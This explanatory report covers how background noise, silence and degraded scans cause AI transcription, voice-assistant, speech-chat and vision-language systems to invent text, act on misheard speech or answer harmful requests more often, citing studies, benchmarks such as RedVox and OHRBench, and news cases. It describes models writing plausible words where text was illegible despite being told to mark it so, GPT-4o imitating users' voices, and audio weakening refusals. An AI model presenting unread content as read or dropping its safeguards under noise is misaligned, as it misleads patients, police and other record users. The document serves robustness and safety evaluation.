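Five competing companies' services invented nothing on the same 187 recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. This comparison favours the competitors, since it uses only recordings on which Whisper had failed. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) also contradicts the conclusion, reporting that three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, wrote text for 25 to 29% of the files in a noise-only set.

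A rate of 1% per ten-second recording becomes a serious problem in long ones. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, mention a researcher who found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. If each ten-second segment fails independently with probability 1.2%, the chance of at least one failure in 133 segments is

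1 − (1 − 0.012)^133 ≈ 80%,

and 133 segments last only 22 minutes. Public meetings usually run longer than that, so the researcher's count is no surprise.

### How often it happens when nobody is speaking

Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence, after excluding every file whose tags suggested a voice or music. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of the clips.

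This is compatible with the 1% rate because the two studies used different denominators. Koenecke and colleagues counted failures among recordings of people talking, and Barański and colleagues counted them among recordings without speech. Suppose a phone service sends Whisper 1,000 segments, of which 980 contain speech and 20 do not. At rates of 1.2% and 40%, the service should expect invented words in about 12 of the segments with speech and 8 of those without. The overall rate would be 2%, and the segments without speech would account for 40% of the inventions despite being only 2% of the audio segments. To predict the rate in a real product, a developer therefore needs to know how much of the audio contains no speech.

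The result also depends on what counts as an invention. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues counted any output as an invention, and 55.2% of the UrbanSound8K clips produced just the word "so". Only 8.5% of the inventions were longer than five tokens. Zolkepli tested 42 clips of room tone. All of the transcripts contained some output, such as a lone full stop, and 61.9% contained words. A safety test should count transcripts with real content separately, since a stray "so" in a call log rarely matters.

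The hallucination rate also depends on settings. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) kept OpenAI's no-speech threshold on and measured a rate of 76.08% on UrbanSound8K, instead of 99.97%. According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a program that many companies use to run models, has no setting for this threshold, so a developer can lose the safeguard without noticing. A rate measured with OpenAI's own code may then be lower than the rate in the product.

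### Which noise triggers it

Many noise tests mix sound over speech at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, which is a poor way to find invented words. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly, mixed noise over the speech at 9 dB, and detected inventions in only 0.3% of the results. When they put noise before or after the speech, the rate rose with the length of the noise, from 0.3% for one second to 11.9% for ten and 44.5% for thirty. Mixing noise over the speech as well made little difference. Silence was almost as effective as noise, producing inventions in 17.1% of results against 21.1%, averaged over the different lengths. These figures count only repeated text and phrases on a list of known inventions, so the true rates are probably higher.

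Whisper's hallucination rates were between 31 and 49% for six broad categories of sound, from animals to background hum, so the kind of sound mattered less than one might expect. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended a sound, Whisper usually wrote something different, which suggests that it isn't simply mistaking particular sounds for particular words.

Pauses within speech have a weaker effect. Koenecke and colleagues found invented text in the transcripts of 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. Pauses and other stretches without a voice took up 41% of the recordings from people with aphasia and 15% of the others. In their regression, a difference of that size raises the odds of invented text by about 28%, while ten extra spoken words raise them by about 75%. Longer pauses are only part of the reason that people with aphasia get more invented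 text.

The choice of recordings can hide the problem. Zolkepli checked 8,000 clips from each of several collections for endless repetition and for words transcribed where a detector found no voice. These failures appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet (uncut YouTube sound), 2.9% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, and 0.01% of clips of carefully read speech. GigaSpeech also draws on YouTube, as well as podcasts, but its rate was 0.41% because its makers kept only the parts with speech. Test audio should therefore keep the stretches without speech at the start and end of calls.

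### Remedies outside the model

The most common remedy is a voice activity detector, a small program that finds the speech in a recording and passes only that to the recogniser. Barański and colleagues tested two detectors on speech with added noise. Without a detector, Whisper's word error rate was 104.8%. The rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors. Silero reduced it to 8.0%, and the older WebRTC detector reduced it to 68.3%.

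Detectors still let some noise through. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues point out that Silero correctly classified only 61% of clips in ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds. In tests by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, another detector reduced inventions to an average of 5.24% over three sound collections without rejecting any audiobook speech. But audiobook readers speak clearly and close to the microphone, so a detector may do worse with a faint or hesitant caller.

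A phrase blocklist deletes known inventions from the transcript after the recogniser has produced it. In the experiment with Silero, the list made by Barański and colleagues, together with a step that removes repetition, reduced detected inventions to zero. That result is circular, because the experiment used the same list and the same repetition check to detect inventions. The word error rate, a fairer measure, was 17.1% with the list, 8.0% with Silero and 6.5% with both.

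A blocklist can't safely remove "thank you", the most frequently invented phrase, because real people often say it. Barański and colleagues left it off their list for that reason. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a smaller list from one sound collection and applied it to UrbanSound8K, the rate fell only from 76.08% to 75.41%. Zolkepli merged several public lists into one of 40,891 phrases, which exactly matched 53.6% of large-v3's output on clips without voices, but also about a fifth of its output on clips with speech. A long list therefore makes sense only after a detector has found no voice in the clip.

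### Changing the model

Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues looked for the source of the problem inside Whisper. Each layer of the decoder has 20 attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens the layer draws on. The researchers switched the heads off one at a time and found that three accounted for most of the invented text on UrbanSound8K. They then retrained only those three on 105 hours of noise paired with empty transcripts.

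Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala left the weights alone and edited the decoder's internal state h while it ran. They compared the states for noise clips that produced text with those for noise clips that did not, found the directions in which the two sets differed most, and removed that part of the state:

h′ = h − α (h Bᵀ) B.

The rows of B are the directions, and α sets how much to remove. Large-v3 needed four directions. The researchers applied the edit either to every recording or only to those that Whisper gave at least a 5% probability of containing no speech.

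| Version of Whisper large-v3 | Noise clips with text (UrbanSound8K) | Word error rate on clean audiobooks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.97% | 2.12% | Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues |
| Three heads retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% | Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% | Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues |
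| Unchanged, with no-speech threshold | 76.08% | 4.06% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
| State edited if speech is doubtful | 2.74% | 6.17% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
| State always edited | 0.87% | 12.95% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |

The two groups' baselines differ, so each result is best compared with the unchanged model from the same source. Retraining three heads barely reduced accuracy on audiobooks, while retraining the whole decoder on noise alone left the model unable to transcribe. Editing the state only when speech was doubtful removed most of the inventions. But it also made Whisper discard 2.86% of the clean audiobook clips as containing no speech, and in a medical dictation tool losing a sentence may be as bad as inventing one.

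Zolkepli argues that training on noise with empty transcripts teaches a model to write less without teaching it to recognise speech. His main example is a Malay version of Whisper whose training included such audio. It wrote words for only 9.3% of clips with non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for Whisper large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and returned nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. Specialising in Malay may explain some of this, but Zolkepli reproduced the pattern in his own training runs. The run that wrote the least recovered 29.2% of spoken phrases.

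To fix this, he added 22,845 synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The training data then included both voices saying "thanks for watching" and noise over which the model should write nothing. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in these recordings, adding them reduced words over voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words over 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and over 47.8% of real voice-free recordings, down from 99.9%. It recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases.

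The first of those reductions was from 26 clips to one, out of only 42 silent clips. The real recordings came largely from a search for audio on which large-v3 had already failed, which is why its rate was nearly 100%. The 47.8% is therefore the share of known failures that remained, and the rate on unselected recordings without voices would probably be lower. The retraining also made transcription less accurate, which an English test would barely show. The word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, but the average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

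No remedy removes all invented text, so a product also needs a way to flag doubtful passages. The two-run comparison that Koenecke and colleagues used works only with a reference transcript, which a live call does not have. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on real speech in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* and found that text-based ones performed worse without a reference. The best detector that needed no reference used the decoder's internal states. Such a detector could help a person find the few passages worth listening to again.

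### How the errors can reach other models

Developers often train new recognisers on transcripts produced by Whisper, because human transcripts are expensive. Zolkepli's examples are Distil-Whisper, the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper, and Granary, a dataset of transcribed speech that NVIDIA used to train two recognisers. The makers of such datasets filter out transcripts that look invented. He argues that this removes the errors but leaves almost no examples of audio that should produce no text, so the new model can still invent words as Whisper does.

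This is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test those models on silence. The existing evidence is mixed. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues cite the original work on Distil-Whisper, which found that model less prone to inventing text on long recordings than Whisper itself. NVIDIA also added non-speech audio when it trained one of its recognisers. Errors that pass the filters are a more direct problem, and can reach language models as well as recognisers. If OpenAI did train GPT-4 on Whisper transcripts of a million hours of audio, some of that text was probably never spoken.

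### False transcripts in police and medical records

In December 2025, a sergeant in Heber City, Utah, told a television station that an AI program had written a police report in which an officer turned into a frog. According to FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, the officer's body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated the story.

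The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) gives an earlier, different account. In it, the city's police chief says he heard about such a report from his son-in-law, who works for the police in West Jordan, and that the film was something like "Harry Potter". The two accounts may describe the same event, so the details are uncertain.

In either version, the words came from a real soundtrack, and the mistake was to treat film dialogue as something that happened at the scene. A voice activity detector would not have helped, because the noise was speech. A test that uses only traffic noise and static would not reveal the problem. Testers should include sound from televisions and radios, and check the final report as well as the transcript.

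An officer reviewing a report would easily catch a statement that an officer turned into a frog, but might miss a confession to theft that came from a film. The Park Record describes one safeguard, a setting in the report-writing program Draft One that inserts obvious errors so that officers have to read the draft. The Summit County sheriff's office considered this setting necessary, found that it reduced the time saved, and decided not to buy the program. Heber City did not have it turned on during its trial.

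Medical records are a greater concern because patients rarely check them. Burke and Schellmann report that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's Whisper-based tool, which had transcribed an estimated seven million visits. When transcribing research recordings, Whisper had invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". Nabla said it was working on the problem and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. But the tool deleted the original audio, so clinicians could not check a doubtful sentence against the recording.

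Similar errors have since appeared in real patients' files. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a patient who found a false statement about drug use in a letter from her doctor. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient organisation Healthwatch England found wrong drugs and diagnoses in transcripts, and that none of the 27 AI scribes in use is regulated as a medical device.

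These cases can't automatically be counted as failures caused by noise, because a wrong drug name may come from a cough, an unfamiliar accent, or the language model that turns the transcript into a letter. To find the cause, someone has to compare the letter with the transcript and the transcript with the recording, which is possible only if the provider has kept all three.

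## Voice assistants and speech chat models in noisy rooms

A voice assistant can act on misheard speech immediately, without anyone checking the words first, whereas an invented sentence in a transcript causes harm when someone reads it.

### A message nobody meant to send

In May 2018, a woman near Portland, Oregon, learned that her Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs the Alexa voice assistant, had recorded a conversation between her and her husband and sent it to one of his employees in Seattle. The employee phoned her and told her to unplug her Alexa devices immediately, according to Pullen (2018) in *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation*. DW reports that the couple had been discussing hardwood floors.

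In a statement to GeekWire, Amazon said the Echo misheard the couple's conversation several times. It mistook a word for "Alexa" and began listening for a command, then interpreted what followed as a request to send a message. It asked aloud who should get the message and matched something the couple said to a name in their contact list. It then asked whether that name was right and interpreted more of the conversation as "yes."

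The four errors in a row were less unlikely than they sound because they weren't independent. The couple kept talking throughout, and each question narrowed the range of replies the assistant would accept. After asking for a name, it presumably only had to pick the contact that sounded closest, and after asking for confirmation, it needed only a single misheard word. The confirmation step gave little protection because the answer came through the same noisy channel as the command. Requiring a tap on a phone screen would have been safer because background conversation could not have triggered it.

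Even an unlikely chain of errors can occur regularly if there are enough devices. Suppose each of the three steps after a false activation goes wrong 1% of the time. Then one false activation in a million sends a message, and ten million speakers with one false activation a day would send ten messages daily. These numbers are invented. The rate of false activations is easier to measure than the chances for the later steps, which are hard to estimate from outside the company.

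### How often television activates a smart speaker

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) was one of the first studies to measure directly how often ordinary sound triggers unwanted behaviour. The researchers put smart speakers with Amazon's, Apple's, Google's and Microsoft's assistants in an insulated cabinet and played them 134 hours of television at about the volume of a casual conversation. The television came from 12 series and contained over a million words of dialogue. They played all of it twice in the United States and twice in Britain.

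A camera recorded when each speaker's light came on. The researchers searched the subtitles for the wake word, the word or phrase meant to activate the speaker, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". If nobody had said it within 20 seconds before or after the light came on, they counted the activation as false. For the Amazon and Google devices, they also compared the camera's results with the companies' logs of recordings, and the two agreed on at least 96% of false activations.

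In their abstract, Dubois and colleagues report 0.95 false activations per hour, or 1.43 per 10,000 words. This was the worst result among 132 combinations of device, wake word and series. It came from a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" while the teen drama *Riverdale* was playing, and is based on about ten activations.

Each device's total over all 12 series gives a better estimate for ordinary use. In the American tests, the speaker with Microsoft's Cortana had the most false activations, 54, followed by the same Echo Dot with 53 and Apple's HomePod with 51. An activation that occurred in both rounds is counted once in these totals, so the Cortana speaker activated falsely between 54 and 108 times in 268 hours of playing, or once every two and a half to five hours. The interval is probably closer to five hours, because most false activations did not recur reliably. A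 household that has the television on for four hours a day could expect about one false activation a day from such a device.

Some of the triggers resembled the wake word. "Pickle" and "head coach" activated devices listening for "Echo", and "according to" activated the Cortana speaker. Many other triggers did not obviously resemble the wake word. The crime series *Narcos* caused the most false activations per word spoken, many of them during Spanish dialogue. Other false activations involved singing, heavy accents or quiet speech. A test that uses only clear English would miss these cases.

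Dubois and colleagues excluded activations from their counts when the device had heard a real wake word. Characters in the series said "computer", one of the wake words Amazon offers, 60 times, and the speakers responded to 12 of these. But viewers don't intend their speakers to start recording when a character says the wake word either.

When the researchers replayed the passages that had triggered an activation, most triggered one in fewer than a quarter of all plays. If a passage activates a speaker 20% of the time, a tester who plays it twice has a 64% chance (0.8²) of missing it. Finding the particular sounds that trigger activations therefore takes many repetitions.

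Replaying the same recordings may also change how a device responds to them. Passages that had activated the speaker in the first rounds often stopped doing so three months later, more so on the Echo Dots than on the other devices. Some decline is to be expected because the researchers replayed only passages that had already caused an activation, but that applies to every brand. Dubois and colleagues suspect that Amazon's system adapts to the voices or content it hears. If so, a developer who reuses the same test recordings will get better results than a new customer would at home.

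The wake word made a large difference. With "Alexa" instead of "Echo", the third-generation Echo Dot had at most 0.18 false activations per hour in any series. Dubois and colleagues suggest a sensitivity setting and a second check on the device before it sends any audio to the company. They measured only recording, so their results don't show how many false activations would have led to an action like the message to Seattle.

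### Models that process sound directly

Many voice systems first transcribe speech and then pass the text to a language model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls these cascaded systems. They can rely on the language model's safety training for text, but they pass on any transcription errors and discard tone of voice. Newer models convert sound into vectors or audio tokens that the language model processes alongside text. Background noise can then influence the answer even when the model has recognised every word correctly. Vectors keep more acoustic detail than tokens, so they probably also retain more of the noise.

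When noise causes a cascaded system to fail, developers can usually find the wrong words in its transcript. A model that processes sound directly may not transcribe the audio, or its transcript may have little to do with how it generated its answer.

For its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on an early speech chat model, OpenAI used a text-to-speech program to convert its written safety tests to clean, human-sounding speech. Rating software classed 99% of the model's answers to text and 100% of its answers to audio as not unsafe. But OpenAI also reported anecdotal evidence that background noise, echo, poor audio quality and accidental interruptions of the model's speech weakened its safety behaviour. It gave no rates for these effects, and it acknowledged that synthetic speech might not represent background noise or people talking over each other.

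GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible messages, which users tend to produce when they cough or use the model in noisy places, such as hands-free in a car. OpenAI had trained the model to speak only in approved voices, so this is an example of natural noise leading to behaviour the developer had tried to prevent.

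OpenAI's remedy was a separate classifier that ends the conversation if the voice deviates from the approved one. In internal tests it caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. The 96% figure depends heavily on how common imitation was in the test. If imitation occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and the classifier wrongly stops one normal conversation in 1,000, about ten out of eleven alarms will be false.

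These findings are dated, and models have since changed in ways that make background sound more important. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI voice models that listen and speak at the same time and decide from moment to moment whether to respond. They have to detect when a user has only paused, and presumably also whether a voice in the room is talking to them. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduces OpenAI models for voice products that can "take action in real time". A developer could test such products much as Dubois and colleagues did, by playing television to an open session for many hours. The test should count spoken replies and tool calls separately, because an unwanted tool call can do more harm than an unwanted reply, which is usually only annoying.

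In *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Google says that this model is better at separating speech from traffic or television. Google DeepMind (2026) warns that Gemini 3.5 Live Translate may not ignore all background audio and that noise may cause artefacts in translated speech. These statements are about product performance and can't be used to derive a rate of unsafe behaviour. In the model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google DeepMind (2026) also mentions an evaluation that used text prompts converted to audio, a method whose limits OpenAI pointed out in 2024.

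Published safety evidence on speech models is sparse. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 models that accept speech and follow open-ended instructions. Only 11 had a documented safety evaluation that stated which languages it covered, and only three of those evaluations covered any language besides English. Three more models, including Gemini 3, had safety tests that did not state the languages. The review lists text and images, but not speech, as the inputs in Gemini 3's tests.

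### RedVox: harmful requests with irrelevant sound

Savoldi and colleagues built RedVox, a benchmark in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Fifty-two volunteer researchers adapted requests from two existing written collections. One covers crime, weapons, drugs, sexual content and self-harm, and the other covers stereotypes about social groups. Only half of the volunteers agreed to publish their data, so the main results use 3,414 of the 6,118 entries.

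In one part of the benchmark, a volunteer reads the harmful content aloud and a short written question follows. A recording might say "I want to buy an unregistered firearm", with the text "Please tell me how". In the other part, the whole request is written, and the model also receives an unrelated six-second clip. Each written request has three such clips, one silent, one with ambient noise and one with babble, meaning many voices at once. The noise comes from the MUSAN collection. The researchers also gave the models the written requests without audio.

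A language model sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and "controversial". Controversial answers are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, such as advice that would be legal only in some countries. The table shows the results across all spoken requests and all written requests with a clip.

| Model | Weights | Unsafe | Controversial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | Closed | 1.1% | 3.2% |
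| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Closed | 2.6% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 3.1% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Open | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 4 (4B) | Open | 5.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Open | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Open | 16.1% | 16.8% |
| Voxtral Small | Open | 21.9% | 18.4% |

The choice of model matters far more than the sound. All else equal, the odds of an unsafe or controversial answer were about 30 times higher for Voxtral than for GPT-realtime-2. Size doesn't explain this, because Voxtral has 24 billion parameters and Gemma 4 only four billion. These percentages don't isolate the effect of noise, because the models also gave some unsafe answers to the written requests alone.

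Most of the open models did worse with a clip than with text alone, by up to about 20 percentage points for Voxtral. Qwen3-Omni did worse with only one of the three kinds of clip.

The comparison between clips is more surprising, because silence raised the odds of an unsafe or controversial answer about as much as noise did. Savoldi and colleagues fitted a regression to the answers of all eight models. Compared with text alone, a silent clip multiplied the odds of such an answer by about 1.7, ambient noise by 1.6 and babble by 1.5. If a model gave such an answer to 10% of the written requests, these factors would raise the share to about 16%, 15% and 14%. A clip of the harmful content read aloud multiplied the odds by 2.6, which would raise the share to about 23%.

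Noise was therefore no worse than silence, and on average slightly better. If this is mismatched generalization, the cause is probably the input's format, not its quality.

The right clean version for a clean–noisy pair depends on the product. If people type and the microphone sometimes stays on by accident, the clean version is the text alone, and the relevant effect is the full increase over it. If the microphone is always open, the clean version is the silent clip, and RedVox gives no sign that background noise is worse than silence on average.

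Some languages may be an exception. Adding noise raised the odds 2.7 times as much in Spanish as in English, and silence raised them 1.9 times as much. But the published data included only three Spanish speakers, and the Spanish part differed more from the full collection than the other parts did, so the finding needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

A more solid result is that testing only in English understates how often the models answer unsafely. Overall, they gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of English requests and 10.0% of requests in the other four languages. Voxtral's rate was 14% in English and 28% in Spanish and French. A developer who measures the effect of noise only in English may miss the users for whom it matters most.

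### What the closed models' results can support

Audio had a weak effect or none on the closed models. In the regression, which used GPT-realtime-2 as its reference, neither Gemini model showed a significantly larger increase from audio than GPT-realtime-2. The increases in odds for Phi-4 and Voxtral were 2.4 to 5.9 times as large as for GPT-realtime-2.

This is encouraging, but GPT-realtime-2 gave only about 38 unsafe answers (1.1% of 3,414 requests). If these were spread evenly over speech, silence, ambient noise and babble, each condition would have fewer than ten. Noise could then raise the rate by half and the increase would be indistinguishable from chance. Counting controversial answers as well gives a larger sample of about 147, but noise may affect borderline answers differently from seriously harmful ones.

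RedVox also leaves out the most obvious noisy situation, a harmful request spoken over background sound. It pairs noise only with written requests, so the noise never hides a word. Savoldi and colleagues excluded requests made entirely in speech because models understand them less well, which would have complicated the results. Testing spoken requests over noise is essential for a voice product. A tester could record each request in a quiet room, then add traffic or other voices to make the noisy versions.

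It also helps to listen to some of the answers, because a grader who reads only transcripts would miss any speech the transcript omits and any imitation of the user's voice. In *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of GPT-realtime-2 describes nonsensical speech that did not appear in the logged transcript. It happened two or three times in about two weeks of testing. The post doesn't connect the problem with noise, and one user's report is weak evidence of how common it is.

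All of the RedVox rates apply only to harmful or stereotyping requests. If one voice turn in 1,000 contains such a request, and background sound raises the share of unsafe answers to these requests from 3% to 5%, the sound causes 20 more unsafe answers per million turns. False activations often happen when nobody has made a request, so a developer should count them per hour of listening rather than per request.

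## Scanned pages and degraded photographs

An optical character recognition (OCR) program can convert a picture of a page to text and pass only the text to a language model, or a vision-language model can process the picture itself. When the picture is bad, traditional OCR programs tend to produce visible errors, such as "rn" for "m" or a string of symbols, so a reader can tell that something went wrong. A vision-language model has learned what text usually looks like, so it tends to read a smudge as a plausible word.

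Many OCR programs are now vision-language models themselves, so a product with a separate OCR step can still produce fluent guesses.

### OCR errors in document search

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer questions about their documents. A search program finds passages that match the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. OCR errors can cause the search to miss a passage, and they can also introduce wrong facts into the passages it finds.

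Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, measured both effects with OHRBench, a set of 8,561 page images and 8,498 questions from fields such as law, finance and product manuals. They distinguish semantic noise, where the OCR program gets the content wrong, from formatting noise, such as stray bold markers or a table in a different notation. To produce semantic noise, they distorted the pages in eight ways, including blur, shadows, creases and streaks from a dirty scanner roller, and ran three OCR systems on the results. The mildest set had one weak distortion per page, the middle set had one strong distortion, and the worst set had two random ones. One annotator kept adjusting the distortions until another could not tell the pages from genuine bad scans. Other testers could easily copy this check.

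Severe semantic noise cut the scores of most search programs and language models by nearly half. Formatting noise mattered mainly for questions about tables, formulas and charts, where scores fell by up to 12.7% in search and 9.1% in answering.

OCR also caused errors without any added distortion. The overall answer score was 36.1 with perfect transcripts and 31.1 with the best of six OCR systems, a drop of 14%. Two of the systems made content errors in 32% and 40% of text blocks of about 130 tokens. Zhang and colleagues chose some pages because they are hard for OCR, so error rates for ordinary office documents are probably lower.

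The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer. A model that replies that the document doesn't give the figure therefore scores about as badly as one that gives a wrong figure, although only the wrong figure is a safety problem. A developer who reuses this benchmark should count these two kinds of reply separately.

The OCR program and the language model also need testing together. With text from Azure's commercial OCR, Qwen2-7B scored 33.8, its highest score with any OCR system in the comparison. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.0 with the same text and did better with the free program MinerU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that formatting tags in Azure's output caused Llama's lower score.

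Even a transcript with every character correct can lead to a wrong answer. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract that set a delivery deadline of sixty days, with an earlier "ninety" struck through. The OCR program dropped the strikethrough, so the text became "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model could not identify the deadline and attributed this to drafting errors. The paper's benchmark of 570 industrial documents shows that OCR accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often the final answer will be wrong. Pages where colour or strikethrough carries meaning had an average OCR accuracy of 82.9%, but the system answered only 52.8% of the questions about them correctly. Watermarked pages had a slightly lower OCR accuracy, 80.5%, but the system answered 90.2% of the questions about them correctly.

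### Invented text on damaged pages

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared traditional OCR programs with vision-language models on 175 microfilmed pages from the time of the Uruguayan dictatorship. They measured the character error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts characters. Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had a median rate of 1.72%, against 11.86% for Tesseract, a traditional program. Qwen's transcripts were nearly perfect for most pages, but a few were so bad that its mean rate was 11.17%, slightly worse than the 10.23% of DocTR, another traditional program.

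The error rate can also stay low despite serious inventions on pages that look fine. On a page of 2,000 characters, replacing one eight-letter surname with another adds at most 0.4 percentage points. Gardella and colleagues found models that swapped people's names or countries, or added names to lists. Noise can't explain most of the swaps, because the print was clearly legible. A tester needs clean and noisy versions of the same pages to measure how many inventions the damage adds.

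Some parts of the pages were too degraded to contain any recoverable text. Most of the models wrote plausible words there, even though the prompt told them not to invent text and to mark unreadable parts as illegible. Different models wrote different words for the same patch, which suggests that the words came from the models' predictions of likely text. Gardella and colleagues give examples of this failure but no rate. Studies that replay real conversations can't measure the rate while they leave out attachments, so a developer has to sample uploaded images separately.

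In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured a related failure, in which a system corrects text it should transcribe. They printed pages with deliberately misspelt words in clear type, so any correction was a mistake. Restoring the normal spelling accounted for none of the errors that two traditional programs made on scrambled words, 27% of those made by Qwen3.5-4B, and 59% of those made by olmOCR-2-7B, a vision-language model specialised for OCR. It also accounted for none of Gemini 3 Flash's errors, so a vision-language model doesn't have to behave this way.

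The misspellings also affected the rest of the page. Altering about 5% of the characters multiplied Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the untouched words by up to 7.3. A grader who checks only the damaged words would miss these errors. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found a similar contrast when they altered characters in printed Greek and Arabic, where all five vision-language models strayed further from the displayed text than either traditional program.

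A test for invented text has to distinguish between gaps that a reader can fill from context and gaps that nobody could fill. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, a 2026 benchmark, does this with scientific figures. It makes some labels unrecoverable by blurring them, and blurs others that a reader can still infer, such as a legend entry that is clear from the colours. The two kinds of blur look alike, but a model should infer the recoverable labels and admit that it can't read the others. A test that counted every filled gap as an invention would penalise sound reasoning.

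The test should also include pictures that are sharp but too small. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) sorts 926 unanswerable questions about images by cause, and some have more than one cause. The relevant part of the image was too small or too low in resolution in 52% of them and hidden in 44%. Blurred or otherwise unreadable text was a cause in only 11%.

The closest test for everyday documents is KIE-HVQA, from *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its 400 questions cover artificially degraded identity cards, receipts and similar documents. A model should transcribe the characters that a person could still recognise and leave the others blank. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o averaged 30.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0. The design is worth copying, but these averages don't show how often the models invented characters they could not read. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters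 (22.8) than on unclear ones (36.1), so the scores must also reflect some other difficulty, perhaps with the required answer format.

### A misread prescription

Suppose a pharmacy scans a faded prescription for "0.5 mg", and the scan loses the decimal point. A traditional OCR program may return "0 5 mg", which looks odd enough that a pharmacist might check it. If a language model then uses this text to fill in a form whose dose field accepts only a number, it may enter 5, and the odd spacing is gone. A vision-language model may read the image directly as "5 mg". In both cases the record shows ten times the intended dose, even though the character error rate on a 1,000-character page is at most 0.2%.

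A scanned prescription might say "do not take with food", with a stain over "not". Instructions to take medicine with food and without it are both common, so a model can't tell from the rest of the sentence which one the doctor wrote. If the instruction were "do not take with alcohol", the model would probably guess the hidden word correctly. Guessing from context works well for predictable words but badly for numbers, names and unusual instructions, which are often the reason somebody consults the document.

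Short words may be at particular risk. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B restored the normal spelling of up to 10% of altered words with four to six letters, but none of those with more than seven. They did not alter words with fewer than four letters, so their results don't cover "not" and "no".

Misreading a faint character is an ordinary mistake that people also make. The safety failure is that the system reports a dose it could not read as if it had read it. The form should therefore accept "illegible" as a value, and the system should show a person the relevant part of the scan whenever this value appears. Adding the option is easy, but the microfilm results show that a model may not use it even when told to, so a developer has to test how often the model does use it.

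### Whether image noise weakens refusals

Noise in a picture might also lead a model to comply with a harmful request. A tester has to compare a noisy picture with a clean one to measure this, because adding any picture can make a model less likely to refuse. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that four open models' refusals of unsafe requests fell by an average of about 32% when the requests included images. The silent clips in RedVox had a similar effect on speech models.

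*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of noisy and clean pictures on seven small open models. The models received each picture with one of 1,200 text prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to lead to offensive continuations. The noise was Gaussian, one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of the brightness range. A response counted as toxic if a classifier scored it above 0.5 for any of several attributes, such as threats or profanity.

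The share of toxic responses rose in all seven models, by between 1.0 and 9.3 percentage points. The smallest increases could be due to chance, since the reported uncertainty for one model on clean pictures was ±1.6 points. But if noise had no effect and the models were independent, the chance of seven increases out of seven would be 0.5^7, or 0.8%. Five of the models also received heavier noise. The rate rose further in four of them, while in MiniGPT-4 it rose slightly further and then fell at the heaviest level.

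The request was in the text, so the noise can't have hidden any of it. In RedVox, by contrast, background noise was no worse than silence. However, the test measures offensive language, not refusals. A rude continuation is much less serious than instructions for making a weapon, and a model could become ruder without becoming more willing to help with weapons.

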